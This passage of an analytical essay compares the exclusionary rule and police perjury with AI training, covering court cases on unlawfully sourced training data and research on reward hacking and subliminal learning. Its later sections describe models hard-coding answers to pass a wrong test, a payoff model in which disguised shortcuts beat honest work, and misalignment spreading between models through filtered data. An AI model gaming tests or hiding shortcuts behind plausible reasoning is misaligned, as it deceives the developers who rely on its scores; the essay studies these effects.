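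Suppression rates also depend on who reviews a case first. In Washington, D.C., judges suppressed evidence on only about 4 percent of felony narcotics charges and 1 percent of weapons charges. Prosecutors there reviewed cases before filing them and could drop those with a bad search, so the low rates don't necessarily reflect careful policing. In Chicago, the police filed charges without such a review, so the bad searches came out in court.

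### Before and after *Mapp*

In 1961, *Mapp v. Ohio* forced about half the states to start excluding illegally seized evidence, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. Oaks studied Cincinnati, whose police kept unusually detailed records. He found no change in arrests or convictions for narcotics and weapons that he could connect with the decision. Gambling convictions fell from an average of 771 a year before *Mapp* to 308 after it. But gambling raids had also fallen, and that decline began in 1959, two years before the ruling.

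Oaks also used the recovery of stolen property as an indirect measure. Police officers had told him that they often had to break the search rules to recover it, so if they had begun to obey the rules, they should have recovered less. The share recovered in Cincinnati did not drop at once but fell gradually from 1963, while in Toronto, where courts did not exclude such evidence, it rose. He thought this might be a slow effect of *Mapp* but did not draw a strong conclusion from it.

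Other evidence suggests that police departments, at least, responded to the rule. A 1963 survey that Oaks describes asked police chiefs, prosecutors, judges, defense lawyers and civil liberties officials what had changed since 1960. In states new to the rule, 75 percent of respondents said the police now followed search law more closely, and 43 percent thought police searches had become less effective. In states that already had the rule, the figures were 57 percent and 9 percent. These are opinions, and only 113 of the 250 people approached replied. The encyclopedia entry *Exclusionary Rule* reports that the use of warrants in major cities rose from a handful a year to hundreds, and that police training began to cover search law. Bandes (2018) also cites reason to think that officers had no such training before *Mapp*.

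An increase in warrants is a real change in procedure, and harder to dismiss than a survey. But it doesn't show how many searches officers still carried out without a warrant. In *Is The Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?*, Canon presented new data and urged critics not to judge the rule a failure too soon.

Atkins and Rubin (2003) looked for an effect on crime instead. Their economic model predicts that police who can no longer search as freely will turn to methods they consider less effective, and crime will rise. When they compared the 24 states that *Mapp* forced to change with the 24 that already excluded such evidence, crime rates fitted the prediction. This is indirect evidence that the rule changed police behavior, because a rule that everyone ignored should not affect crime. But searches are only distantly linked to a state's crime rate, and the 1960s brought many other changes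 that may have affected the two groups of states differently. Crime rates also can't show whether police made fewer illegal searches or fewer searches of any kind.

### How many cases are lost

Two studies from 1983 examined how often cases are lost because evidence is excluded. Thomas Davies estimated that illegal searches led to the release of between 0.6 and 2.35 percent of people arrested for felonies. Bandes notes that most of the exclusions were in drug cases and very few involved violent crime. Peter Nardulli, using court files from several counties, found that prosecutors lost well under 1 percent of their cases because of exclusion. His follow-up, *Societal Costs of the Exclusionary Rule Revisited* (Nardulli, 1987), examined 2,759 Chicago cases and again attributed only a minor share of lost cases to the rule.

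Supporters of the rule often cite these figures, which do answer the complaint that the rule sets large numbers of criminals free. The figures are much less informative about deterrence. Courts would suppress little evidence if the police obeyed the law, but also if judges were reluctant to suppress it, prosecutors had already dropped the bad cases, or officers lied about their searches. In the model, a low suppression rate could mean either that d is high enough to deter officers from breaking the law or that it is too low to deter them.

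### Asking the officers

Myron Orfield tried to get around this in a 1987 study by interviewing 22 Chicago narcotics officers and tracing what happened after nine suppressions. He reported a deterrent effect. Officers learned search law through the narcotics courts, and they found it punishing to lose a conviction and embarrassing to sit through a suppression hearing. A student review on Wake Forest University's website criticizes the study as an uncontrolled set of anecdotes that nobody could repeat. That is a fair objection to using the study to judge the size of the effect, but interviews are a sensible way to find out whether suppression has any way of influencing officers.

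While working as a prosecutor in the Chicago courts in 1964, Oaks saw that prosecutors rarely explained to officers why a judge had suppressed their evidence. Many patrolmen left confused and bitter, and some assumed that somebody had taken a bribe, though experienced detectives did not. Orfield's officers were also specialists, which may explain part of the difference between his findings and what Oaks saw.

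Akers and Lanza-Kaduce (1986), in *Exclusionary Rule Legal Doctrine and Social Research on Constitutional Norms*, gave officers in one city a confidential questionnaire. Searches of doubtful legality were associated with the officers' own moral view of such searches and with department policy, but had no direct relation to the exclusionary rule. Heffernan and Lovely (1991), in *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule*, distinguished whether officers understand the search rules from whether they do things they believe to be illegal, which a count of suppressions cannot do. Exclusion can directly deter only violations that officers believe to be illegal, although it may encourage departments to prevent misunderstandings through training.

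### Drugs on the ground

The evidence most awkward for the deterrence theory comes from a study of misdemeanor narcotics arrests in New York, which Columbia law students published in 1968. It covered the six months before *Mapp* and the same six months a year later, and used the arresting officers' accounts of how they had found the drugs. After *Mapp*, an officer who searched someone's pockets without grounds risked losing the case. But if the suspect dropped the drugs as the officer walked up, or was holding them in plain view, the officer could lawfully pick them up and make the arrest.

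In the students' figures, which Oaks reprints, uniformed officers said they had found the drugs hidden on the person in 31 percent of their arrests before *Mapp* and 9 percent afterwards. The share in which officers said the suspect had dropped the drugs or held them in view rose from 28 to 40 percent. The total number of arrests by uniformed officers hardly changed, so the number of these arrests rose from roughly 90 to 130. New York's drug users are unlikely to have become that much more careless within a year, which suggests that some officers had changed their accounts of how they found the drugs.

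Judges and lawyers called this "dropsy" testimony. The students concluded that uniformed police were inventing grounds for arrest to get around *Mapp*, and the two judges and two prosecutors they interviewed agreed. The students were more cautious about the Narcotics Bureau, a specialist squad, where the share of cases involving dropped drugs rose from 17 to 43 percent. The Bureau's arrests had halved, from 1,468 to 726, so the number of dropped-drugs cases had grown far less than their share. The students took the halving as a sign that the Bureau had given up illegal searches. Oaks replied that a fall in arrests does not show whether the remaining ones were legal.

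Police and prosecutors gave Oaks an innocent explanation for at least some of the change. Officers without a warrant may have started rushing at suspects more often, hoping the suspects would panic and throw the drugs away. If so, the testimony was true and *Mapp* did change police conduct, though hardly in the way the Court wanted. The records can't distinguish this explanation from lying, because they contain only what the officers wrote. But it would be surprising if every officer had switched to rushing suspects, and later evidence makes widespread lying easier to believe.

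Much of that evidence appears in Slobogin (1996), *Testilying*. The title is a word New York police officers used for lying in court. In the 1990s, a commission on police corruption under Judge Milton Mollen heard how officers did this. An officer who had searched a car illegally would claim that the driver had run a red light and that the drugs were in plain view. After illegally searching a person, the officer would report a bulge in a pocket. Officers could also lie to get warrants. In one Massachusetts case, an informant called "John" supplied the grounds for 31 search warrants in ten months, and the court concluded that John had probably never existed.

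In Orfield's 1987 interviews, 76 percent of the officers thought that police shaded the facts about their grounds for a search, though most considered outright perjury infrequent. His second study, published in 1992, surveyed Chicago judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers, who believed on average that police committed perjury about 20 percent of the time. Defense lawyers put the figure at 53 percent where searches were at issue. Only 8 percent of all respondents thought that officers never or almost never lied in court. These figures are guesses by people with an interest in the matter, but prosecutors have little reason to exaggerate police perjury. Slobogin adds that many respondents did not count a lie at a suppression hearing as perjury, so the estimates may understate how often they thought police lied.

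Kamisar (2003), in *In Defense of the Search and Seizure Exclusionary Rule*, recalls that before California began excluding evidence in 1955, its officers frankly admitted to illegal entries. They had no reason to hide them. Kamisar supports the rule, and one can read the officers' candor as a sign that they had little fear of the law. But it also means that courts had better information about police conduct before they began excluding evidence. Police lying did not fade as officers got used to the rule. Chicago Appleseed's *Fear and Silence* (2023), based partly on 14 interviews with lawyers, journalists and others, describes false police testimony as a continuing problem in Chicago.

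### Why more data may not help

Oaks concluded that his evidence did not show whether the rule deterred illegal searches, and he doubted that any single test could. After *Mapp*, every state had the rule, so there was no American city without it to use for comparison. Illegal searches rarely leave a written record, and the existing records may change even if police search the same way as before. Oaks still wanted to abolish the rule for searches and let victims sue for damages instead, which was a judgment about where the burden of proof should lie.

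Grant goes further and considers such studies irrelevant, because she thinks the Constitution requires exclusion whatever its effect on the police. Her argument works only for someone who already accepts that constitutional duty. A court that justifies exclusion as a deterrent, as the Supreme Court does, is claiming that exclusion changes what the police do, so patchy evidence of that effect is a problem for its justification.

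In *Why Liberals Should Chuck the Exclusionary Rule*, Slobogin relies on theories of behavior and motivation because the data are inconclusive. He argues that exclusion is poorly designed to deter individual officers from most illegal searches. This is plausible for a patrolman who never hears what became of the case, but less so for a homicide detective whose work is judged by convictions.

### When a rule changes conduct and when it changes the story

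The New York figures suggest adding a lie to the model. Suppose a court suppresses evidence 90 percent of the time when an officer admits to the shortcut. An officer who invents a lawful story escapes if the judge believes it, and judges believe such stories 60 percent of the time. The officer now has three options:

| What the officer does | Chance of usable evidence |
|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 0.20 |
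| Takes the shortcut and admits it | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Takes the shortcut and lies | 0.6 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.38 |

Exclusion works perfectly against rule-breakers who admit what they did but fails against those who lie about it. Always suppressing evidence from admitted shortcuts would barely help, because lying would still succeed 36 percent of the time. Lying would stop being worthwhile only if judges believed no more than about 26 percent of the false stories. That is hard to achieve because the only other witness is usually the defendant, and Slobogin reports that judges who suspect perjury often feel too unsure to act on it.

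A rule about process is more likely to change conduct if the court has evidence of the process beyond the word of the person it is judging. A time-stamped record or a neutral witness lowers the chance that a false story succeeds. A warrant application fixes the officer's story before the search, which prevents some later invention, but "John" shows that the court is still relying on the officer's own account.

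Exclusion also works better when the people gathering evidence want to use it at trial. Oaks expected it to work better for confessions than for searches, because police usually question suspects to get evidence for a trial but search for many other reasons. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who spent months observing one city's police, similarly found that the rule restrained officers roughly in proportion to the seriousness of the crime, since they needed a conviction in a case such as murder.

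Officers must also be able to understand the rule and learn when they have broken it. If judges also mistakenly suppress a tenth of the evidence from lawful searches, following the rules yields only 0.18 and the original threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.7. Errors at that rate have a modest effect in the model, but an officer who thinks rulings are random has no reason to adjust to them.

Finally, a better lawful route weakens the temptation. If quicker warrants raised q from 0.2 to 0.4, the threshold in the original model would fall from two thirds to one third, and lying would no longer be worthwhile in the table. Slobogin's *Testilying* similarly proposes a more flexible standard for the grounds police need, along with damages in place of exclusion and clear penalties for lying. Critics will object that a looser standard reduces illegal searches partly by making more of them legal.

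### From officers to models in training

The inequality carries over to training an AI model surprisingly well. Suppose a model can solve a problem properly, with a 20 percent chance of a correct answer, or use a leaked hint, with a 60 percent chance. The scoring rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 if a checker notices the hint. Reinforcement learning tends to strengthen whichever method earns more on average, so if the checker catches fewer than two thirds of the successful shortcuts, it favors the hint. If copying openly earns 0.06 and copying behind plausible working earns 0.38, it favors the disguise. (Experiments have tested how far real models behave like this.)

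But training changes the model directly, so the model need not weigh anything up. An officer has to hear about the penalty, believe in it and decide that the risk is not worth taking. Many of the weaknesses that Oaks found in exclusion, such as the prosecutor who never explains the ruling or the sergeant who sympathizes with the officer, have no counterpart in training, because a low score always affects the model that earned it.

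Exclusion is supposed to work mainly as a threat, so it can deter officers who have never lost a case. In simple reinforcement learning, a penalty acts only on what the model actually tries, so it doesn't directly discourage a shortcut that never comes up in training. Training also can't reward a convincing disguise unless the model stumbles on one, whereas an officer can think of the dropped-drugs story the day after reading about *Mapp*.

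The analogy fails altogether when someone refuses an answer from a finished model. The refusal doesn't change the model unless it becomes training data, and it deters nobody within the exchange. It can only deter the company that built the model, which can weigh consequences much as a police department does and may also control most of the records of what it did.

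## Should a correct answer be refused because the training data were wrongly obtained?

The closest AI counterpart to drugs found in an illegal search is a model that works well but was built from data the company had no right to take. A regulator can make the company delete the data, but by then training has shaped the model, and the company can go on selling it. The officials in *Silverthorne* tried much the same thing when they returned the papers and kept what they had learned.

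### Orders to delete the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has sometimes ordered companies to delete their models as well as the wrongly obtained data. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested Facebook users' data through a personality quiz, required the firm to delete any algorithms or equations derived even partly from that data. The firm was already bankrupt, so it had little to lose by deleting them.

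According to the FTC, the photo-storage company Everalbum misled many users about whether face recognition was switched on, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used faces from users' photos to develop recognition technology. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the resulting models. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the settlement because it made the company give up what it had gained by deception. In 2022, the weight-loss company WW and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data they had collected from children without parental permission.

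Unlike these three cases, the FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid depended on a model giving wrong answers. Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. The FTC objected that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. It banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them. Greater accuracy would have resolved much of that complaint, but it would not have helped the parents of Kurbo's users.

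European regulators make the consequences depend more on what the model still contains. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Part of it deals with models that developers trained unlawfully on personal data. If such a model still contains personal data and its developer keeps using it, the authorities decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If another company uses the model, they consider whether that company suitably checked how the developer had built it. But if the developer has made the model anonymous, so that the chance of extracting anyone's data from it is insignificant, the original breach does not make later use unlawful.

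The authorities can still punish the developer for the breach, and they may order it to erase the model if milder measures are not enough. The Board's approach protects people whose data someone could still extract, while the FTC's also stops a company from keeping what it gained. An anonymous face-recognition model built from stolen photos might be allowed under the Board's approach but not under the FTC's.

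### Pirated books and borrowed headnotes

Judges in copyright cases have had to consider how a company got its data separately from how it used them. In the United States, the fair use doctrine allows some copying without the owner's consent, particularly when the copy serves a new purpose. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of their books, and Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025. He wrote in his summary, reproduced in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025), that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair. He also found it fair for Anthropic to scan print books it had bought, but not to keep pirated copies in a central library.

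Alsup also doubted that training could excuse piracy. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes him calling the piracy of otherwise available books "inherently, irredeemably infringing," even if a developer trains on the copies immediately and then discards them. He did not decide the case on that basis, because Anthropic had kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again.

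Whether a company bought or pirated a book has no bearing on whether its model's answers are true. If the two copies contain the same words, and the company trains on either in exactly the same way, it will get the same model and the same answers. A company that collects data carelessly may also check it carelessly, but then the reason to doubt the answers is the quality of the data. Anyone who rejects a correct answer because of the piracy itself needs a reason other than doubt about its accuracy.

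Anthropic settled before a trial on damages. In July 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to a $1.5 billion payment and overruled objections that it was too small, Reuters reported in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The payment comes to about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Some authors and publishers opted out and sued separately, and two law firms have appealed their exclusion from the attorneys' fees. Because of the settlement, Alsup's reasoning remains the view of one trial judge, and no appeals court has reviewed it in this case.

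Anthropic also agreed to destroy the downloaded files. The authors' lawyers say in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that the company certified that it had not used material from the two pirate libraries in any commercial model, but the Associated Press says Anthropic used pirated books to train Claude. Nobody can settle that difference by reading Claude's answers, so the public has to rely on the company's records and its word.

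In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the wrong was in how the material was used. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from opinions. It hired a firm to write about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with several passages marked great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers took many of the questions from headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

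Ross's product returned only text from judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and never showed anyone a headnote. A trial judge nevertheless ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, and the federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw. The training would still have been unlawful if Ross had given a lawyer exactly the right passage.

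This was the first ruling by a US appeals court on whether AI training is fair use, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross had already shut down in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, and lawyers expect others to test soon how far the ruling extends, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. That objection is somewhat persuasive here, since Westlaw's editors generally follow the language of the court whose opinion they summarize.

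### A poisonous tree for models

Developers now often train new models on text generated by older ones. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, worry that this practice could hide infringement. A copyright owner normally proves copying by showing that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. If one model is trained on pirated novels and a second is trained on the first one's filtered output, the second may depend heavily on the novels without producing text that resembles any of them. Mukherjee and Chang therefore propose borrowing the "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule from criminal procedure.

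Suppose a court rules that the company behind model A infringed copyright by training it on novels. The proposal applies only after such a ruling. Another company trains model B on licensed text, then refines it on 100,000 sample answers, 30,000 of them generated by A. None of these answers copies a sentence from a novel.

A novelist who sues B's developer must first show that B is "principally derived" from A. B would qualify if it started from a copy of A's internal numbers or was trained to imitate A. Here the novelist would point out that 30 percent of the sample answers came from A. A court would probably consider that a material share, though no fixed percentage is required. Even 2,000 of A's answers might be enough if they gave B one of its core abilities, such as writing fiction.

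The court would then presume that B is tainted unless the developer could prove a clean lineage with licenses, lists of every dataset and a record of which model was built from which. That defense fails in this example because A's 30,000 answers are in the records. The developer could instead remove the taint by retraining B from scratch on clean data, or by using "unlearning" methods that try to remove the influence of particular data, with independent audits to check that they worked. Rewording A's answers would not count. B's licensed base was clean, so going back to it and repeating only the final stage ought to be enough, although Mukherjee and Chang describe a rebuild as starting from scratch.

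Now suppose a third company refines model C on answers of which 30 percent came from B. If influence were simply proportional, A's share in C would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, and in a fourth model of the same kind it would be under 3 percent. The proposal has no such discount. As long as each model depends materially on a tainted one, the presumption passes down in full. (Whether a model also picks up its predecessor's habits from such data is a separate, technical question.)

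Mukherjee and Chang compare their second defense to attenuation, the exception for weak causal links, but their defense requires the developer to do something. Distance from the copying is not enough, because a company would use that distance to hide it. As a result, the developer of the fourth model may have to answer for a wrong that it did not commit and could not easily have discovered.

Under the proposed remedies, a judge would order a model destroyed only in exceptional cases. The judge could instead order royalties, disable only the affected part of the model, or bar the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. The temporary ban resembles the reasoning in *Nix v. Williams* because it removes the head start and leaves the developer roughly where it would have been without the violation.

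For now, the proposal would apply to few AI systems. Mukherjee and Chang treat Ross as a model case, but it was a closed search engine that wrote no text of its own, so many later systems are unlikely to derive from it. They also cite Anthropic's pirated library as an example of unlawful sourcing. But Judge Alsup found the training itself to be fair use, and a settlement is not a finding that a model was trained unlawfully. Under that ruling, Claude would probably not meet the proposal's trigger.

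Mukherjee and Chang accept that copyright law does not currently recognize a poisonous-tree rule. The legal scholar Mark Lemley warns that a strict one could penalize valuable later products that infringe nothing. He would consider the infringer's state of mind, how easily the owner could enforce the right against infringing products, and how much the final product contributed. Mukherjee and Chang reply that courts could hardly apply those tests at each step in a chain of models. Some plaintiffs, including Getty Images and the *New York Times*, have gone further than either side by asking courts to order the destruction of models trained on their work.

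Shifting the burden of proof is the most persuasive part of the proposal. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines 24 proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21. People challenging a system often cannot justify their request for evidence without already having some of it. B's developer would hold the records in the same way, although DNA software is not a language model. The proposal only partly solves this problem, because the novelist must still show that B derives from A before the burden shifts, and the best evidence of that is also in the developer's files.

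### Deletion, payment and the people who rely on the model

Deterrence is more plausible for AI companies than for patrol officers, because a company that loses a model loses money. It is unclear whether deterring a company requires taking away its model, or whether having to pay enough money would be sufficient.

Suppose that buying and scanning a book costs $30, and that pirating it later costs $3,000, as in the Anthropic settlement. Piracy is then a bad bargain whenever the chance of having to pay exceeds roughly 1 percent. But the settlement covers fewer than half a million books, while Anthropic downloaded around seven million copies, many of them duplicates or, as the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains, books that did not qualify. Spread over all the copies, $1.5 billion is about $214 each, and the threshold rises to 14 percent. The calculation also leaves out the value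 of a head start. A company that expects to beat its rivals by six months may gladly accept the risk. A temporary ban or a deletion order might take away that lead, which a payment years later does not.

Harsher penalties also give companies more reason to conceal what they did. Inventing a licensing history would be the corporate version of "dropsy" testimony. Mukherjee and Chang have a good answer to this problem, since a developer that must prove a clean lineage gains nothing by losing its records. But smaller companies may find that proof expensive. Mukherjee and Chang expect standard certificates for clean data to lower the cost, and they note that licensed music services grew after courts stopped Napster from sharing songs for free. Training data may be harder to license than recorded music because it has far more owners.

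Deletion can also hurt people who had no part in the wrong. Suppose a hospital relies on a model that spots tumors, and the developer took one in every thousand training scans without permission. Deleting the model might deprive current patients of an accurate diagnosis, while the people in those scans would gain little if nobody could extract their images from it. When a criminal court excludes illegally obtained evidence, the government that broke the law at least shares the loss, but here much of the loss would fall on the hospital's patients. Retraining without the disputed scans, with a deadline that lets the hospital keep working, seems much better than immediate deletion.

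Payment suits some wrongs better than others. Authors sell books, so money can replace much of what they lost, although some thought $3,000 too little. Kurbo's families were not selling their children's health data, so paying them afterwards would in effect force a sale. The case for deletion is strongest when the main wrong was the lack of consent or when a model may still reveal somebody's data, and weaker when the main loss is a missed sale and the model is useful to many people.

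The integrity argument, that nobody should profit from a wrong, applies most directly to the company that took the data. It also applies to some extent to a business that knowingly builds on a model trained on the data, and to a public agency that buys the model after a court has ruled against its developer. It applies much less to a nurse who asks the model for a drug dose. If the nurse confirms the dose but refuses to use it, the patient goes untreated, the people whose data the company took get nothing, and the company still has its model.

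## What does a model learn from correct answers reached in the wrong way?

A nurse can use a correct drug dose from a model without changing the model, but training on that answer changes it in ways that depend on more than whether the dose was right. The developer trains on the text the model wrote, often including the reasoning trace, and this makes all of that text more likely. If the text is then used to train another model, that model can learn a bad habit along with the correct answers.

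### What an update strengthens

A model writes in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next piece a probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(text) = log P(piece 1) + log P(piece 2 | piece 1) + log P(piece 3 | pieces 1 and 2) + …

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each update adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise this sum, in proportion to the reward. Suppose a trace of 300 pieces leads to a one-piece answer, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The reward multiplies all 301 terms equally, so an irrelevant remark in the trace gets the same weight as the step that solved the problem.

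Idle remarks mostly cancel out over many attempts, because they appear in both failures and successes and common methods score each attempt relative to the others. Training still reinforces anything that is more common in the rewarded text than in the model's usual output. The same is true of a popular alternative, in which developers collect many attempts, discard those with wrong answers and fine-tune a model (train it further) on the rest. This amounts to giving a reward of 1 to each text they keep and 0 to each one they discard.

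Training directly strengthens the written method, but its effect on the hidden computation is less certain. It makes a text more likely through whichever internal change is easiest, and that change may not strengthen the computation that first produced the text. For the bookshelf problem, the easiest change was probably for the model to start getting the answer from the problem ID.

### Honest solutions that increased cheating

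*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), tests this directly. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple coding problems, each with a few test cases, one of which was incorrect. One problem asks for the smallest of three numbers, and the incorrect test gives 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. A correct program returns 0 and fails that test, while a hack passes it by checking for exactly those three numbers and returning 20.

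The researchers first had the model write solutions under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) that told it to pass the tests, even if that meant writing special cases for incorrect ones. It hacked 28 percent of the time. They then took ten attempts at each problem, picked one that was not a hack, and filtered the results again. A language model did most of the judging, but a researcher also read many solutions and removed two or three hacks that the judge missed. This left 146 honest solutions. Finally, they removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the same model on these solutions and their reasoning.

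After fine-tuning, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind, and nearly as often as a model trained normally on only hacks. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, the same sort of honest data made hacking less frequent, as one would expect.

The difference seems to come from the reasoning. The model mentioned the test cases in half the traces, said it intended to pass them in 32 percent, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20 percent. In the smallest-number problem, it noticed the bad test, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the program without it. With the system prompt removed, the model was training on ordinary requests followed by a lot of reasoning about how to pass tests. The researchers read ten traces at random and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

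The same 146 solutions had different effects on other OpenAI models. GPT-4o hacked more after training on them, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high hacking rates to begin with, hacked less. Some invented numbers show how one process could produce both results. Suppose a model thinks about the tests in 10 percent of its traces, and hacks after 40 percent of those traces but only 5 percent of the others. Its hacking rate is

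0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 8.5 percent.

Training on honest solutions halves both of the conditional rates, but it also raises the share of test-minded traces to 50 percent. The new rate is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.025 ≈ 11 percent,

which is worse than before. A second model that already thinks about the tests in 80 percent of its traces starts at 33 percent, and the same training brings it down to 11. In the real experiment, every model also ended up hacking more than it did after training with the system prompt left in.

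One of the two main objections from readers of the post is that nobody trained a model on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If hacking still increased in that model, the reasoning could not be the whole cause. ariana_azarbal and colleagues agreed that this comparison would be valuable. They have some indirect evidence against a hidden signal peculiar to GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the data. The data also affected other models, which such a signal probably would not. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so a hidden signal may have contributed.

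The other objection is to the comparison with a model trained only on hacks. That model's training prompts asked for hacks, so it could have learned to hack when told to rather than by default. The objection is sound, and it makes "nearly as much as training on hacks" a weaker result than it sounds. It does not affect the comparison with the model before training.

The effect could also come from hacks that the judge missed. But the researchers had earlier seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed to identify the hack. These results all come from one kind of task and a very small dataset, and the researchers think the effect almost certainly does not explain why leading models hack today.

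### Habits that leave nothing to read

Someone who read those 146 traces closely could at least have found the talk of tests. But Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's traits can also pass to another model through data that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original setup, in which a "teacher" model received a system prompt saying that it loved owls and then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the prompt, on the rest. The student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than an ordinary copy did.

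Traits also passed through computer code and correct worked solutions to math problems. Some were more harmful than a fondness for owls. Earlier fine-tuning had made some teachers broadly misaligned, meaning that they behaved badly in many different situations. These teachers also passed on their misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations.

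The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model. A theorem in the original study helps explain why, and its main idea takes only a few lines. Let θ be the internal numbers of the shared starting model and θ + δ those of the teacher, where δ is a small change that gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to small changes in the internal numbers. A student that starts at θ and takes one small step toward copying the teacher's output moves by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its dot product with δ:

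δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The result cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student that starts from a different model has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers less than the experiments do. It applies to a single small training step and a teacher whose parameters have been slightly altered, whereas the owl-loving teacher differed from its student only in its prompt. The theorem also doesn't establish how far the student moves, which could be too little to notice.

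Gisler and colleagues tested the effect on ordinary English. They asked a teacher model to reword sentences on topics such as how microscopes magnify objects, and kept a paraphrase only if a second model scored its faithfulness above 0.95 out of 1. This is close to screening by correctness, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. A student model trained on 10,000 paraphrases from a teacher told that it loved dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a student whose teacher had no such prompt. The increase was 11 points for eagles and only two or three for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

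In another version, the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, such as by calling them vicious bullies. Its student still came to favor dolphins, by 18 points. Reading about dolphins does not by itself explain this, because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect. The teacher also rarely softened the insults, as a further check of the accepted paraphrases found only seven such cases for dolphins, or 0.3 percent. All of these experiments used one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and no people checked the paraphrases systematically, so subtle differences in meaning remain possible.

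A student model can learn from a teacher without seeing any text the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of numbers or invented syllables, in groups of eight lists. A judge, which was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal, scored each list, and reinforcement learning favored the lists that scored above their group's average. The researchers compared each student with an otherwise identical one whose judge preferred a different animal.

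To a first approximation, one update changes the student's preference in proportion to

Σ A(c) × k(c),

summed over the lists c. Here A(c) is how far above average the judge scored a list, and k(c) is how much more likely that list becomes when the student's preference shifts toward the judge's animal. If the judge's bias happens to favor lists with a positive k, the student's preference moves the judge's way. The bias can be as slight as scoring larger numbers a little higher.

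Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. They excluded two as invalid and established a transfer in 17 of the other 46. The effects were small. A transfer of the size they use for illustration changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 percent, and in several of those 17 combinations the student's actual choice of animals hardly changed. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed, which is good evidence that the scores carried it. They detected no transfer from judges built on a different family of models. But when they replaced the judges that preferred an animal with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those preferences carried over to the students' answers.

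### Is subliminal learning an artifact?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on one method of fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular way to save computing power. It freezes each large table of internal numbers, W₀, and trains only a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are thin matrices, α controls the size of the change, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take. With a low rank, training has to fit the data with a few broad changes, which may also alter other behavior.

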